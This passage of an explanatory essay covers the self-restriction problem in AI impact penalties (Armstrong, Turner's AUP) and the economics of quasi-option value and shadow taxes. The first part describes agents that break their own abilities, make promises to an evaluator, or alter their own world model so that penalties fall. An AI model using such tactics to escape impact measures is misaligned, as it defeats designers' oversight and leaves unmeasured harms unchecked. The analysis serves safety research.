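The robot does best by staying where it is unless it imposes the ban, which makes the task worth doing. This holds even if imposing the ban takes a whole turn, in which case the total is still 0.094.

Armstrong shows that the two older baselines, the starting state and inaction since the start, have the same weakness. In both, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, so a robot *n* steps away receives a penalty of *p* × |*γ*^7 − *γ*^*n*| after every move. With the same numbers, the penalties on the short route total 1.04. The robot can avoid all of them by ensuring that it can never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns, wherever it stands.

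### Paying to have fewer choices

Armstrong calls an agent *time-inconsistent* between two moments if, at the earlier one, it would give up some reward to limit the choices it will have at the later one. The robot fits this definition, since it would give up as much as 0.161 in reward for the ban. Armstrong worries that such an agent is open to a *money pump*, in which its surroundings extract reward from it and it gets no advantage in return. That description doesn't quite fit the robot, because a smaller penalty is an advantage by its own measure, although the designer gets nothing.

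People limit their own choices too, usually because they expect to change their minds. A smoker who hands over the cigarettes at bedtime expects to want one in the morning. Lattimore and Hutter study a formal version of this, in which the way an agent discounts the future, and therefore its preferences, can change as it ages. Armstrong's robot, by contrast, doesn't want to go south now and won't later, so the ban blocks a move it would never have made. Only the imagined robot in the penalty formula, which goes for the red button, would have gone south.

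In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020), he looks for the cause. The stepwise baseline is one suspect, because it resets at every turn. But the starting-state baseline never resets and has the same trouble. Armstrong traces the problem to the fact that the penalty contains a search for the agent's best policy. He writes the penalty as a function

*f*(*μ*, *A*, *s*, *s′*)

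where *μ* is the environment, *A* is the set of actions available to the agent, *s* is the current state and *s′* is the baseline state. If *f* doesn't depend on *A*, it is an ordinary reward that depends on states alone, and the agent can't lower it by giving up actions. With the stepwise baseline, *f* depends on the previous state as well, which many ordinary rewards do. An attainable value, however, is the score of the best policy that the agent can build out of *A*. If the agent removes an action from *A*, the best policy may get worse, and the penalty changes although nothing else in the world has.

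So the argument covers only some side-effect penalties. The crude penalty in SafeLife, which counts every cell that differs from its initial state, doesn't reward an agent for restricting itself. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call measures *indexical* when they depend on what the agent itself can attain. They contrast these with a proposal to track billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, which a robot can't change by disabling its own arm. They add that indexical measures have the same problem when an agent hands tasks to another system.

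Tracking facts is also difficult because someone has to choose which facts to track. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates that it has nudged the Earth very slightly and that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

Overman and Bayati's method allows arbitrary scores in place of attainable values, so whether an agent can gain by limiting itself depends on how the scores are chosen. The agent gains nothing by doing so if an overseer scores each action by the harm it is likely to do. If the scores are attainable values, as they were in the grid with eight species, Armstrong's argument applies.

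### Four moves

A smaller, made-up example shows more clearly which penalties reward destruction. A robot makes two round trips from a hall to a kitchen, carrying parcels there on its back. Its only auxiliary goal is to fill a kettle with its arm, which it never needs for the deliveries. The attainable value on that goal is 0.5 in the hall and 0.9 in the kitchen, so over the four moves it goes 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5. Doing nothing leaves the value unchanged, the penalty's weight is 1, and there is no discounting.

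Before it sets off, the robot can break its own arm, which permanently reduces the value to 0. It can instead restrict the arm partly, for instance by fitting a brake that slows the arm in the kitchen, so that the value is 0.5 in both rooms.

| What the designer penalizes | Keep the arm | Break the arm first | Hold the value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change from step to step | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
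| Losses from step to step | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gains from step to step | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Any difference from the starting value | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Any shortfall from the starting value | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Any excess over the starting value | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot with a working arm is penalized for four changes of 0.4, and the robot with a broken arm for a single drop of 0.5. If only losses count, the robot with a working arm is penalized 0.4 each time it leaves the kitchen. In the last three rows, the designer measures the value after each of the four moves. The robot with a working arm is 0.4 above its starting value twice, while the robot with a broken arm is 0.5 below it all four times.

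If the penalty counts losses, breaking the arm leads to a large penalty under a fixed starting baseline, because the loss is counted again at each later step. Under a stepwise baseline, the loss is counted only once, because the broken arm then becomes part of the baseline. If the penalty counts only gains, breaking the arm incurs no penalty under either baseline. The stepwise baseline also causes a problem in an example from Krakovna's post, where a car is penalized for accelerating towards a pedestrian at a red light but can then drive on without further penalty.

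The right-hand column is a harder test for all these penalties. The partial restriction incurs no penalty in any row, so penalizing any difference from the starting value removes the robot's reason to break the arm but not its reason to slow the arm down. Only the penalty on shortfalls gives the robot no reason to touch the arm, because leaving it intact incurs no penalty either. But penalizing only shortfalls also gives up the protection against an agent that disables its off switch.

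### The general condition

An agent gains by restricting itself if what it saves in penalties is worth more than what the restriction costs it:

*β* × (penalty on the intended path − penalty on the restricted path) > task reward lost + cost of making the restriction

Here *β* is the penalty's weight. The robot doesn't need the arm for its job, so breaking it loses no task reward. If breaking it also takes no effort, the right-hand side is zero, and the robot gains from any reduction in the penalty.

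With a stepwise penalty on every change, destroying the option incurs one penalty equal to its current attainable value. The agent therefore gains by destroying the option when the value's rises and falls would otherwise add up to more than that penalty plus the terms on the right. A single large rise can be enough. If a job raises the value from 0.2 to 0.9 in one move, the penalty is 0.7 for the move but only 0.2 for destroying the option first.

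Under a stepwise penalty on losses alone, an agent gains by destroying an option only if it would otherwise regain value it had lost. If the value only ever falls, the total loss can't exceed what the agent had at the start, so destroying the option early doesn't reduce the total penalty. The robot in the example has a reason to break its arm because it regains the same 0.4 each time it enters the kitchen and is penalized for losing it each time it leaves.

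If a penalty always compares the current value with the starting value and counts only shortfalls, destroying options can never reduce it, because a value of zero is the largest possible shortfall. A penalty that counts increases as well as decreases is less reliable than it appears in the table. Suppose the starting value is 0.2 and the job keeps the value at 0.9 for four moves. The total penalty is then 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 for the intended path, but only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for destroying the options.

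A longer job can also strengthen the incentive to destroy. Under the stepwise penalty on all changes, each additional trip to the kitchen and back adds 0.8 to the total penalty for keeping the arm, while the penalty for breaking it stays at 0.5. Discounting weakens the incentive, because the penalty for destruction comes immediately and the other penalties come later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, the penalties on losses in the example fall from 0.8 to 0.65, which is still more than 0.5. With a factor of 0.7, they fall to 0.42, and the robot keeps its arm.

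The penalty may be even smaller if the agent can destroy its options by neglect. Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees that an agent receives no penalty for doing nothing. If the robot has to oil its arm to keep it from seizing up, it can lose the arm by not oiling it and avoid even the 0.5 penalty.

### When the episode ends

In AUP, finishing a task can count as destroying every option. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the penalty for reaching it, before scaling, equals the agent's full remaining attainable value.

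An agent therefore incurs a penalty if it ends the episode early to escape later ones. This is an advantage of penalizing the ending, because Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept being shut down without having a reason to shut itself down. But the penalty also changes the totals for an agent that intends to finish. Suppose the parcel robot ends the episode with a fifth action. If it has kept its arm, its penalties are 1.6 for the four moves and 0.5 for ending the episode, or 2.1 in total. If it broke the arm at the start, it has nothing left to lose at the end, so its total is still 0.5.

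The robot was going to give up the option anyway, so breaking the arm only makes that penalty come earlier. Without scaling or discounting, the total penalty for keeping the option is its starting value plus twice the sum of its rises, because the value has to fall again by whatever it has risen. Destroying the option at the start incurs a penalty equal to the starting value alone, so any rise along the way makes destruction the option with the lower penalty. If the designer counts only losses, the total for keeping the option is the starting value plus the sum of the rises, so any rise still gives destruction the lower penalty.

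AUP's scaling changes this result because it divides each penalty by the value that doing nothing would leave, so the penalty for ending the episode is 1 however much value is left. In the example, the penalties for the four moves are 0.8, 0.44, 0.8 and 0.44, and ending the episode brings the total to about 3.5. If breaking the arm leaves a tiny, constant amount of value, the robot receives a penalty of about 1 for breaking it and 1 for finishing. Breaking the arm still reduces the total by about 1.5, but the robot no longer avoids the final penalty. If no value remained, the formula would divide by zero, which Turner and colleagues rule out by requiring the scale to be positive.

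With several auxiliary goals, scaling the penalty mildly deters an agent from destroying its own options. If the agent destroys its value on one goal, it shrinks the number that the designer divides the penalty by, so every later change in the surviving goals brings a larger penalty.

### A restriction as just another state

Armstrong himself raises the first objection. The argument treats actions and states as separate, so the robot shrinks its set of actions when it bans moves south. A modeller could instead keep the set of actions fixed and add a state in which choosing "south" does nothing. The ban is then part of the state, and the penalty depends only on states. By Armstrong's own result, the agent is time-consistent, because it doesn't want to change its future self's set of actions, only to enter a state in which some of those actions don't work.

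This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't change the behaviour. Armstrong points out that the two descriptions are almost completely isomorphic, meaning that nearly every feature of one has a counterpart in the other, and he concludes that in practice it isn't enough for an agent to be a reward-maximiser. The parcel robot breaks its arm whether the modeller records the damage as a missing action or as a state called "arm broken". Ericson and Laibson list a preference for commitment separately from dynamically inconsistent preferences. With the ban written into the state, the robot has only the first, because its preferences never change but it will still give up reward to restrict its own later actions.

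A designer who tests an agent for stable preferences may therefore find nothing wrong. The early gridworld tests also provide little evidence about the danger. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It had no action for disabling any of its own abilities, so AUP's success in those five worlds doesn't show that an agent using it would avoid disabling them.

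A reader of Armstrong's post, sudhanshu_kasewa, asked whether such free actions exist. If a robot can break its own legs and the designer's model has no such action, the designer has described the world wrongly, which is a different mistake from choosing a bad penalty. That is a fair criticism of the free ban, but it doesn't fix the penalty. If the designer adds leg-breaking to the model, the planner has a new state to aim for, and the calculation comes out as before, except that the agent loses a turn.

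### Restrictions that people would welcome

An agent that limits itself isn't always doing harm. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that an agent may have to become more capable to reach its goal, and that a penalty on gains then gives it a reason to give up some later abilities. It might end up with narrow, specialized power instead of general power, which the commenter saw as something designers want. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot restricts itself in a way that benefits everyone when it leaves its water bucket outside the room full of electronics.

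The ban on going south also has an advantage, since the robot won't press the red button while the ban lasts. That would be a perfectly good result if pressing the button were what the designer feared. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) makes the general point that self-restriction changes what the penalty limits. The designer meant to restrict the agent's *power* to do something, but after the agent restricts itself, the penalty only restricts *doing* it.

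But designers who use these penalties use the red button, or the kettle, as a stand-in for all the harms they haven't thought of. They rely on the attainable values of different goals rising and falling together, so that protecting a few arbitrary goals protects many others. Self-restriction breaks that link, because the agent can give up the abilities that the designer measures and keep the ones its task requires. For example, the parcel robot without an arm can still run over the cat. Adding more auxiliary goals should help, since it is harder for the agent to give up the ability to pursue all of them and still do its task. However, the agent still gains from any restriction that lowers its total penalty by more than it lowers its task reward.

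Whether a restriction is welcome depends on who else wanted the option. Nobody minds if a robot loses the ability to turn south for twelve turns, but the owner of the parcel robot may well mind the loss of its arm. The penalty does not distinguish between the two cases.

### Who works out the penalty?

Sudhanshu_kasewa's other comment on Armstrong's follow-up was that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. Something outside the agent could calculate it as though the agent had never restricted itself. The parcel robot would then face the same penalties with a broken arm as with a working one, so it would have no reason to break the arm.

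Destroying its own options lowers an agent's penalty from an outside evaluator only if the evaluator notices that the agent can do less and adjusts its calculation. sudhanshu_kasewa also raised the possibility that an agent able to tell the evaluator it has lost an ability may be able to tell it other things, such as that it will always follow the policy with the smallest penalty. If the evaluator believed this, it would leave actions with larger penalties out of its calculation, and the agent would escape the penalty by making a promise.

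An evaluator that ignores all such news has to keep a record of what the agent could originally do and calculate attainable values for the agent as it originally was. This is easy on a small grid. But in AUP as Turner and colleagues built it, the agent learns its attainable values from experience, and a robot that has lost its arm gets no more experience of filling kettles.

An agent that calculates its own penalty may not need to destroy any options to avoid it. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent which measures its impact with its own model of the world has an incentive to alter the model until its plans look harmless. They think this incentive is stronger than the better-known one to tamper with a reward signal. Tampering with the reward only gets the agent a higher number, whereas an agent that has removed the penalty by altering its model can go on to pursue its goal in the real world.

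## How do economists value an option that an irreversible act would close?

The value of keeping an option open depends on what the decision-maker will know by the time they could use it. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents a version of the 1974 models by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, in which an agency can develop a tract of wild land now, later or never.

The model has two periods, and development is permanent. The agency knows what each choice would yield in the first period but not in the second. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none. Before the second period, the agency learns what each choice would yield then, whether or not it has developed anything. Fisher and Hanemann defend this last assumption by pointing out that people discover the uses of a wild plant by studying it, not by clearing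 its habitat. The advice can change if only development produces the information.

### Four plans and three differences

Traeger's notation uses 0 for a period in which the agency leaves the land alone and 1 for a period in which it develops the land. For example, *u*₂(0, 1) is the second-period benefit when the agency leaves the land alone in the first period and develops it in the second. *E* is the average over the possible outcomes. The last column gives the values for the made-up valley that an agency can dam. The dam yields 20 in the first period and 60 in the second, while the wild valley yields 5 in the first and either 110 or nothing in the second.

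| Plan | Value | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | *V*(1) = *u*₁(1) + *E* *u*₂(1, 1) | 80 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | *V*ˡ(0) = *u*₁(0) + *E* max[*u*₂(0, 0), *u*₂(0, 1)] | 90 |
| Wait, then choose without learning | *V*ᵖ(0) = *u*₁(0) + max[*E* *u*₂(0, 0), *E* *u*₂(0, 1)] | 65 |
| Never develop | *V*ⁿ(0) = *u*₁(0) + *E* *u*₂(0, 0) | 60 |

The two plans that involve waiting differ only in the order of *E* and "max". An agency that learns picks the better use of the land in each possible case, so its plan is worth the average of those best results. An agency that does not learn has to average each use's value across the cases and then pick one use for all of them. Learning can't lower the value of waiting, because an informed agency can ignore the news and do what it would have done without it.

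The valley's quasi-option value and Dixit-Pindyck value follow by subtraction, and so does a third quantity, simple option value:

quasi-option value = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0) = 90 − 65 = 25

simple option value = *V*ᵖ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0) = 65 − 60 = 5

Dixit-Pindyck option value = max[*V*ˡ(0), *V*(1)] − max[*V*ⁿ(0), *V*(1)] = 90 − 80 = 10

Simple option value is what the agency gains from being able to build later rather than never, if it learns nothing in the meantime. In the valley example it is 5, because a dam built in the next period yields 60 and the wild valley yields 55 on average. None of the three values can be negative.

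### When to build

The usual test in cost-benefit analysis is *net present value*, the value of building now minus the value of never building. In the valley this is 80 − 60 = 20. This is positive, so building passes the test, even though waiting is better.

Traeger proves two rules that correct the test. With quasi-option value, the agency should build now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

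In the valley, 20 is less than 25 + 5, so the agency should wait. The agency should wait whenever the Dixit-Pindyck value is above zero. If that value is zero, the agency should build now if net present value is positive. Otherwise, it loses nothing by never building.

The two rules always agree. When waiting is at least as good as building now, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals quasi-option value plus simple option value, minus any positive net present value. In the valley, this gives 25 + 5 − 20 = 10. When building now is better, the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, although quasi-option value and simple option value may not be.

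Traeger illustrates the rules with a project that costs 1 and returns either 2 or nothing, with equal chances. If the agency postpones the project, it discounts both the cost and the return by a factor of 0.9. The project's net present value is zero, and so is its simple option value, because investing next year without knowing the return would also break even on average. But if the agency learns the return while it waits, it can invest only when the return is 2. This gives it a half chance of a gain worth 0.9 today, so waiting is worth 0.45, which is both the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value.

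In Traeger's other main example, the successful project returns 4, which raises net present value to 1. Investing blindly next year is worth 0.9, and waiting to learn is worth 0.5 × 3 × 0.9 = 1.35. Quasi-option value is therefore 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45, as before, and simple option value is 0.9. An agency that compared net present value with quasi-option value alone would invest at once, because 1 is more than 0.45. That would be a mistake, because waiting to learn is worth 1.35.

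The table adds three more cases. The first changes the successful project's return to 1.5, and the second repeats the project that returns 4, but with a discount factor of 0.6. The third is the widget factory from Dixit and Pindyck's book, as worked through in *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). The factory costs 1,600, and the price of a widget moves from 200 to either 100 or 300.

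| Project | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam in the valley | 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| Returns 2 or 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | Wait |
| Returns 1.5 or 0 | −0.25 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 | Wait |
| Returns 4 or 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Returns 4 or 0, discount factor 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Build now |
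| Widget factory | 600 | 227 | 545 | 173 | Wait |

With the lower discount factor, the agency should invest immediately even though quasi-option value is still 0.3. For this project, waiting is better only if the discount factor is above two-thirds. Arrow and Fisher made the general point in 1974 that irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting, but an agency should still act if enough benefit remains.

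Myrick Freeman, another environmental economist, concluded in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, reply that Freeman had instead calculated the net benefit of preservation, *V*ˡ(0) − *V*(1). That difference can be negative. In the case with the discount factor of 0.6, it is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agency should build.

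### What the information is worth

Quasi-option value is 0.45 whether the successful project returns 2 or 4, because information is valuable only where it changes what the agency does. If the agency would otherwise invest next year without knowing the outcome, learning that the project will succeed doesn't change its decision. Learning that the project will fail saves it a cost of 1, discounted to 0.9. This happens half the time, so the expected saving is 0.45.

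If the agency would otherwise leave the project alone, learning helps it only when the news is good. When a successful project returns 1.5, investing without learning first loses money on average, so the agency would not invest. Learning lets it earn a profit of 0.5 half the time, which is worth 0.225 today.

Quasi-option value is always the smaller of the average loss that information lets the agency avoid and the average gain that it lets the agency collect. In the valley, damming in the next period is 50 worse than preserving if the wild valley is worth 110, and 60 better if it is worth nothing. The averages are 25 and 30, so quasi-option value is 25. The 2015 finance paper reaches the same result by treating the averages as the prices of two financial contracts, a put and a call. Quasi-option value is therefore highest when the later decision is closest, and shrinks towards zero as one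 choice becomes obvious.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimated quasi-option value for the wild relative of corn that botanists found in Mexico, using a simplified model of the American corn market and some invented probabilities. A cheaper perennial corn would be worth at most $6.82 billion, and the chance of any benefit was one in four, so preserving the tract had an expected future benefit of $0.763 billion. They assumed that developing it had an expected future benefit of $3.111 billion, about four times as much. Quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion, so the agency should develop the tract at once only if doing so yields at least that much more than preservation in the present period. An analyst who ignored learning would approve development if it yielded any more than preservation in that period.

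The figure is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. Fisher and Hanemann admit that they were "cheating" by valuing the grass after someone had already found it. Before the discovery, an agency would have needed to survey the area and guess how likely it was to contain anything useful.

They also suggest surveying the planner. The survey would describe the decision and ask how much the planner would pay for information that will arrive before the next choice, assuming that nobody develops the land first. They concede that the question is complicated and meant for a sophisticated official, not the general public. The answer may also depend on the wording, since people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

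Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agree with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a complete analysis of the decision and can't be measured separately and then added. To find the valley's 25, an analyst has to know that waiting and learning is worth 90. The analyst can then compare 90 with 80 and decide without using quasi-option value. Adding 25 to the 90 would count the benefit of learning twice. Quasi-option value is useful as a correction, such as a shadow tax on development, when a decision-maker leaves learning out.

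### A floor under quasi-option value

Decision theorists already had a quantity called the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with the information than without it. Quasi-option value looks like the same thing, but it assumes that the agency waits. The ordinary value of information lets the agency choose the best present action in each case:

value of information = max[*V*ˡ(0), *V*(1)] − max[*V*ᵖ(0), *V*(1)]

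The value of information in the valley is 90 − 80 = 10, because an agency that expected to learn nothing would build now and get 80 rather than wait and get 65. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, found that the value of information bounds quasi-option value, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989) specify that it is a lower bound. The two are equal if the agency would wait even without learning. If the agency would build now even if waiting would bring information, the value of information is zero because the agency would never use it, but quasi-option value can still be positive.

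The 2015 finance paper disputes the bound, but it wrongly treats Hanemann's value of information as identical to the Dixit-Pindyck value. The Dixit-Pindyck value can exceed quasi-option value, as the paper finds, without contradicting Hanemann. Suppose that building the dam takes the whole present period, so that a dam started now yields nothing until the next. Building now is then worth 60. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 90 − 60 = 30, above the quasi-option value of 25. But without learning, the agency would in this case prefer to wait, so the ordinary value of information is 90 − 65 = 25 and the bound holds.

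A more serious limit is the assumption that the agency develops everything or nothing. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need changing when it can develop any fraction of the land. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a chapter also titled *Quasi-Option Value*, explains why. When the agency can choose how much to develop, the value of learning no longer equals the tax that would correct its decision, and without further assumptions that tax can be negative. When it is negative, the prospect of better information leads the agency to develop *more* today. Leaving extra land undeveloped is worthwhile only if it makes the information more useful by enough to cover the cost.

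Graham-Tomasi proves that this doesn't happen in one broad class of problems, which includes felling a forest or extracting a mineral when each further unit left in place adds less benefit than the last. Even in these problems, the prospect of better information slows extraction only if the news might be good or bad. If the agency would keep cutting whatever the research found, it cuts as much today as it would without the research.

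### Are the two option values the same?

Environmental economists and investment theorists developed their concepts of option value separately. Fisher (1997; journal version 2000), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists could use the much larger body of results on investment, including the theory of financial options.

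Fisher put the benefits of developing land into Dixit and Pindyck's formulas and subtracted. In the notation used here, the subtraction is

max[*V*(1), *V*ˡ(0)] − max[*V*(1), *V*ᵖ(0)]

Fisher then cancelled the terms that appear on both sides, which left *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0), or quasi-option value. The cancellation is valid only if waiting is the better choice in both brackets, and in the valley it is not. There, the original expression gives 90 − 80 = 10, while the simplified version gives 90 − 65 = 25. Fisher had also replaced "never" with "later, without learning" in the second bracket, so his expression was not quite Dixit and Pindyck's even before he simplified it.

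Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, published in final form in 2005, pointed out flaws in the proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a *pure postponement value*, *V*ᵖ(0) − *V*(1), which is the value of delay without learning. For the agency in the valley, the pure postponement value is −15, so a quasi-option value of 25 gives a Dixit-Pindyck value of 10. According to the 2015 finance paper, Fisher conceded in a reply that the two values are equal only in special cases.

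In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) tried to defend part of the claim. They observed that Fisher had in mind an agency that would hold off even if it expected to learn nothing, whereas Mensink and Requate had in mind a firm that would invest at once. For Fisher's agency the two values are equal, provided that the alternative to investing now is worth *V*ᵖ(0). That condition is a large concession, because Dixit and Pindyck themselves compare investing now with never investing. With the slow dam, where the agency would hold off anyway, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 25 if the alternative is to build later and 30 if the alternative is never to build.

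*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) gives the exact relationship for all these cases. Where waiting is at least as good as building now, the values are equal only if simple option value equals net present value, or if simple option value is zero and net present value is negative. The project that returns 2 or nothing meets this condition because both quantities are zero. The dam and the widget factory do not meet it, so the values are not mathematically equivalent.

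Economists still disagree about which value to use. The 2015 finance paper recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value, partly because quasi-option value does not depend on what the agency could earn today. If the dam's yield in this period rose from 20 to 25, the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall from 10 to 5, while quasi-option value would stay at 25. This is a good reason not to use quasi-option value as a complete decision rule, but it isn't a defect in the measure, because the extra income doesn't change what the agency could learn and Traeger's rule counts that income through net present value. Traeger finds the Dixit-Pindyck value more convenient for making decisions and the other two more useful for showing why waiting is worthwhile.

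### Waiting without a deadline

The agency in the two-period model can postpone its decision only once, but a firm can usually put off building a factory for as long as it likes while the factory's prospects rise and fall. The firm therefore needs a *trigger*, a value at which it stops waiting and invests. The Pindyck survey that introduced the factory making one widget a year also covers this problem.

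Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and would be worth *V* today if finished. *V* changes continuously and at random, with a volatility (*σ*) of 20 per cent, roughly the typical size of its proportional change in a year. The interest rate (*r*) is 4 per cent. The payout rate (*δ*), also 4 per cent, is the income a finished factory earns each year as a share of its value. A firm goes without this income while it waits. If investors don't mind risk, *V* neither rises nor falls on average, so the firm's only gain from waiting is the chance to react to what happens.

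A firm that invests when *V* first reaches some trigger *T* makes a profit of *T* − 100 on that day. The day may be a long way off or may never come, so today each unit of that profit is worth only

(*V* ÷ *T*)^*b*

where *b* is the positive solution of

½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*b* − *r* = 0

With these figures the middle term disappears, leaving 0.02 × *b*(*b* − 1) = 0.04, so *b* is 2. If *V* is now 100, a trigger of 150 is worth 50 × (100 ÷ 150)² = 22.2 to the firm. A trigger of 200 is worth 100 × (100 ÷ 200)² = 25, and a trigger of 300 is worth 22.2 again. A higher trigger means a larger profit but a longer and less certain wait, and the best trigger here is 200, twice the cost. In general, the best trigger is the cost multiplied by *b* ÷ (*b* − 1).

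A firm that followed the net present value test would invest as soon as *V* passed 100. Investing at 150 would earn a profit of 50, but waiting for *V* to reach 200 is worth 100 × (150 ÷ 200)² = 56.25. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 6.25. This difference shrinks as *V* rises and reaches zero at 200, where the firm no longer has any reason to wait.

The 2015 finance paper argues that quasi-option value can't handle problems like this, because it needs a fixed date for the later decision and falls to zero as that date moves further into the future. That is true when the analyst considers a single later date, but an analyst can also compare the best plan that responds to news with the best plan the firm could fix today. At a value of 100, a plan fixed today is worth nothing, because the factory's expected value equals its cost whenever the firm builds it. The plan that responds to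 news is worth 25, so quasi-option value is 25, the same as the Dixit-Pindyck value.

The trigger varies with volatility and the payout rate, so it is not always twice the cost. With a volatility of 10 per cent and the other figures unchanged, it falls to about 142, and with 40 per cent it rises to about 373. If the payout rate is 8 per cent and volatility 20 per cent, the trigger is about 139, because the firm gives up twice as much income for each year of delay. All these figures assume that the firm can see *V* at every moment and at no cost. A firm may be able to follow the price of widgets that closely, but no market provides a daily value for a wild valley.

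## What charge on lost options would be correct?

An agency that plans for what it will learn doesn't need a charge on irreversible acts, because it already counts the full value of waiting. A charge is useful only when the decision-maker leaves something out, and the correct charge is the amount that makes up for the omission.

### The shadow tax

Fisher and Hanemann consider a planner who works only with today's expectations. In the made-up valley, this planner compares 80 for damming now with 65 for waiting without learning, and builds. The right comparison is 80 with 90. To correct the planner, they subtract a charge *t* from the value of building, chosen so that the gap between the two plans comes out right:

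*V*ᵖ(0) − [*V*(1) − *t*] = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*(1)

The value of building cancels, which leaves *t* = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0), the quasi-option value. With a charge of 25, building is worth 55 to the planner, which is 10 less than waiting and matches the true advantage of waiting. Economists call this charge a *shadow tax* because it only has to enter the calculation and nobody has to collect it.

A smaller charge would also work here, since any charge above 15 makes the planner wait. Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, point out that many different taxes lead to the right decision. They call the smallest the "minimum corrective tax" and set it to zero wherever the planner would have chosen correctly without a tax. But whoever sets this minimum must already know the right decision.

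The agency needs less information to set the full shadow tax, because the tax doesn't depend on what the dam would yield in the present period. If only the builder knows that yield, the agency can still set the tax at 25. A builder who ignores learning will then go ahead only if the yield is above 30, which is exactly when building now is better than waiting. A charge of 40 would also stop the dam that yields 20, but it would wrongly stop one that yields 35.

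Costello and Kolstad apply the tax to a mine whose environmental damage will become known on a fixed date, and the owner owes it only on ore extracted before then. Their numerical example is loosely based on gold. A unit sells for $1,234 today and costs $100 to extract elsewhere, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the world's reserves run out after 31 years. Suppose that in ten years this mine's cost per unit, including damage, will prove to be either $10 or $150, with equal probability. Mining now is worth $1,154 per unit on average, and committing today to mine in ten years is worth $1,146. Waiting to learn the cost before deciding is worth $1,156, because the owner of a high-cost mine can put off extraction until year 31, when the cost is lower in today's money. The shadow tax is therefore about $10 and the minimum corrective tax about $8.

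### A total and a marginal charge

*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) distinguishes quasi-option value from a quasi-option tax. *Quasi-option value* is the total amount by which learning raises the value of a plan. The *quasi-option tax* is a marginal charge on each further unit of irreversible development. Graham-Tomasi shows that the tax equals the expected discounted loss over the cases in which the decision-maker would undo the development if that were possible. In the valley, the agency would want to undo the dam only if the wild valley turned out to be worth 110. This happens half the time and leaves the agency 50 worse off, so the tax is 25. The quasi-option value is also 25, because the agency builds either a whole dam or none.

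The two differ when the agency can choose how much to develop. In a hypothetical forest of 100 hectares, clearing the first hectare brings a net benefit of about 40 per period, and each further hectare brings 1 less than the one before. An agency that considers only the current period clears 40 hectares. Next period, the benefit from the first hectare will be either 70 or 10, with equal chances, and cleared land never grows back.

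If the figure rises to 70, the agency will clear more land and have no regrets. If it falls to 10, the agency will wish it had cleared only 10 hectares. The thirtieth hectare brings a benefit of 10 now and an even chance of a loss of 20 later, which is an expected loss of 10. The agency should therefore stop at 30 hectares, and a tax of 10 per hectare makes it do so.

Quasi-option value in this forest is 450, because if the agency clears nothing now, its best plan for the next period is worth 1,250 with learning and 800 without. A flat charge of 450 for the right to clear anything would not stop an agency that ignores learning from clearing all 40 hectares, since clearing them would still be worth 1,600 − 450 = 1,150, against 800 for waiting. If the 450 were spread over the whole forest, the charge would be 4.5 per hectare, and the agency would still clear more than 35 hectares.

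Graham-Tomasi proves that the tax rises as the uncertainty widens. With possible figures of 60 and 20 instead of 70 and 10, the tax would be 6.7 per hectare. With 70 and 50 it would be zero, because the agency would never regret the 40 hectares it wants to clear now.

The correct charge is also zero for any option that its holder would give up anyway. In Graham-Tomasi's model, passing one more hectare of wild land to the next period has a shadow price of zero if the agency will develop that hectare then. In the valley, if the wild river could never be worth more than 50 and the dam will yield 60, the right tax on the dam is zero, although the dam destroys the same river.

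Total and marginal amounts also differ when someone reserves money against losses an AI agent could cause, as in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). If an agent can already lose $1 million at worst, giving it the power to make an irreversible $600,000 mistake may not raise the total reserve. The paper therefore prices each irreversible act against its own safe default. This incremental price is positive even when the total stays the same, whereas a designer who charged only for increases in the total would charge nothing for the new power.

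### The charge depends on the omission

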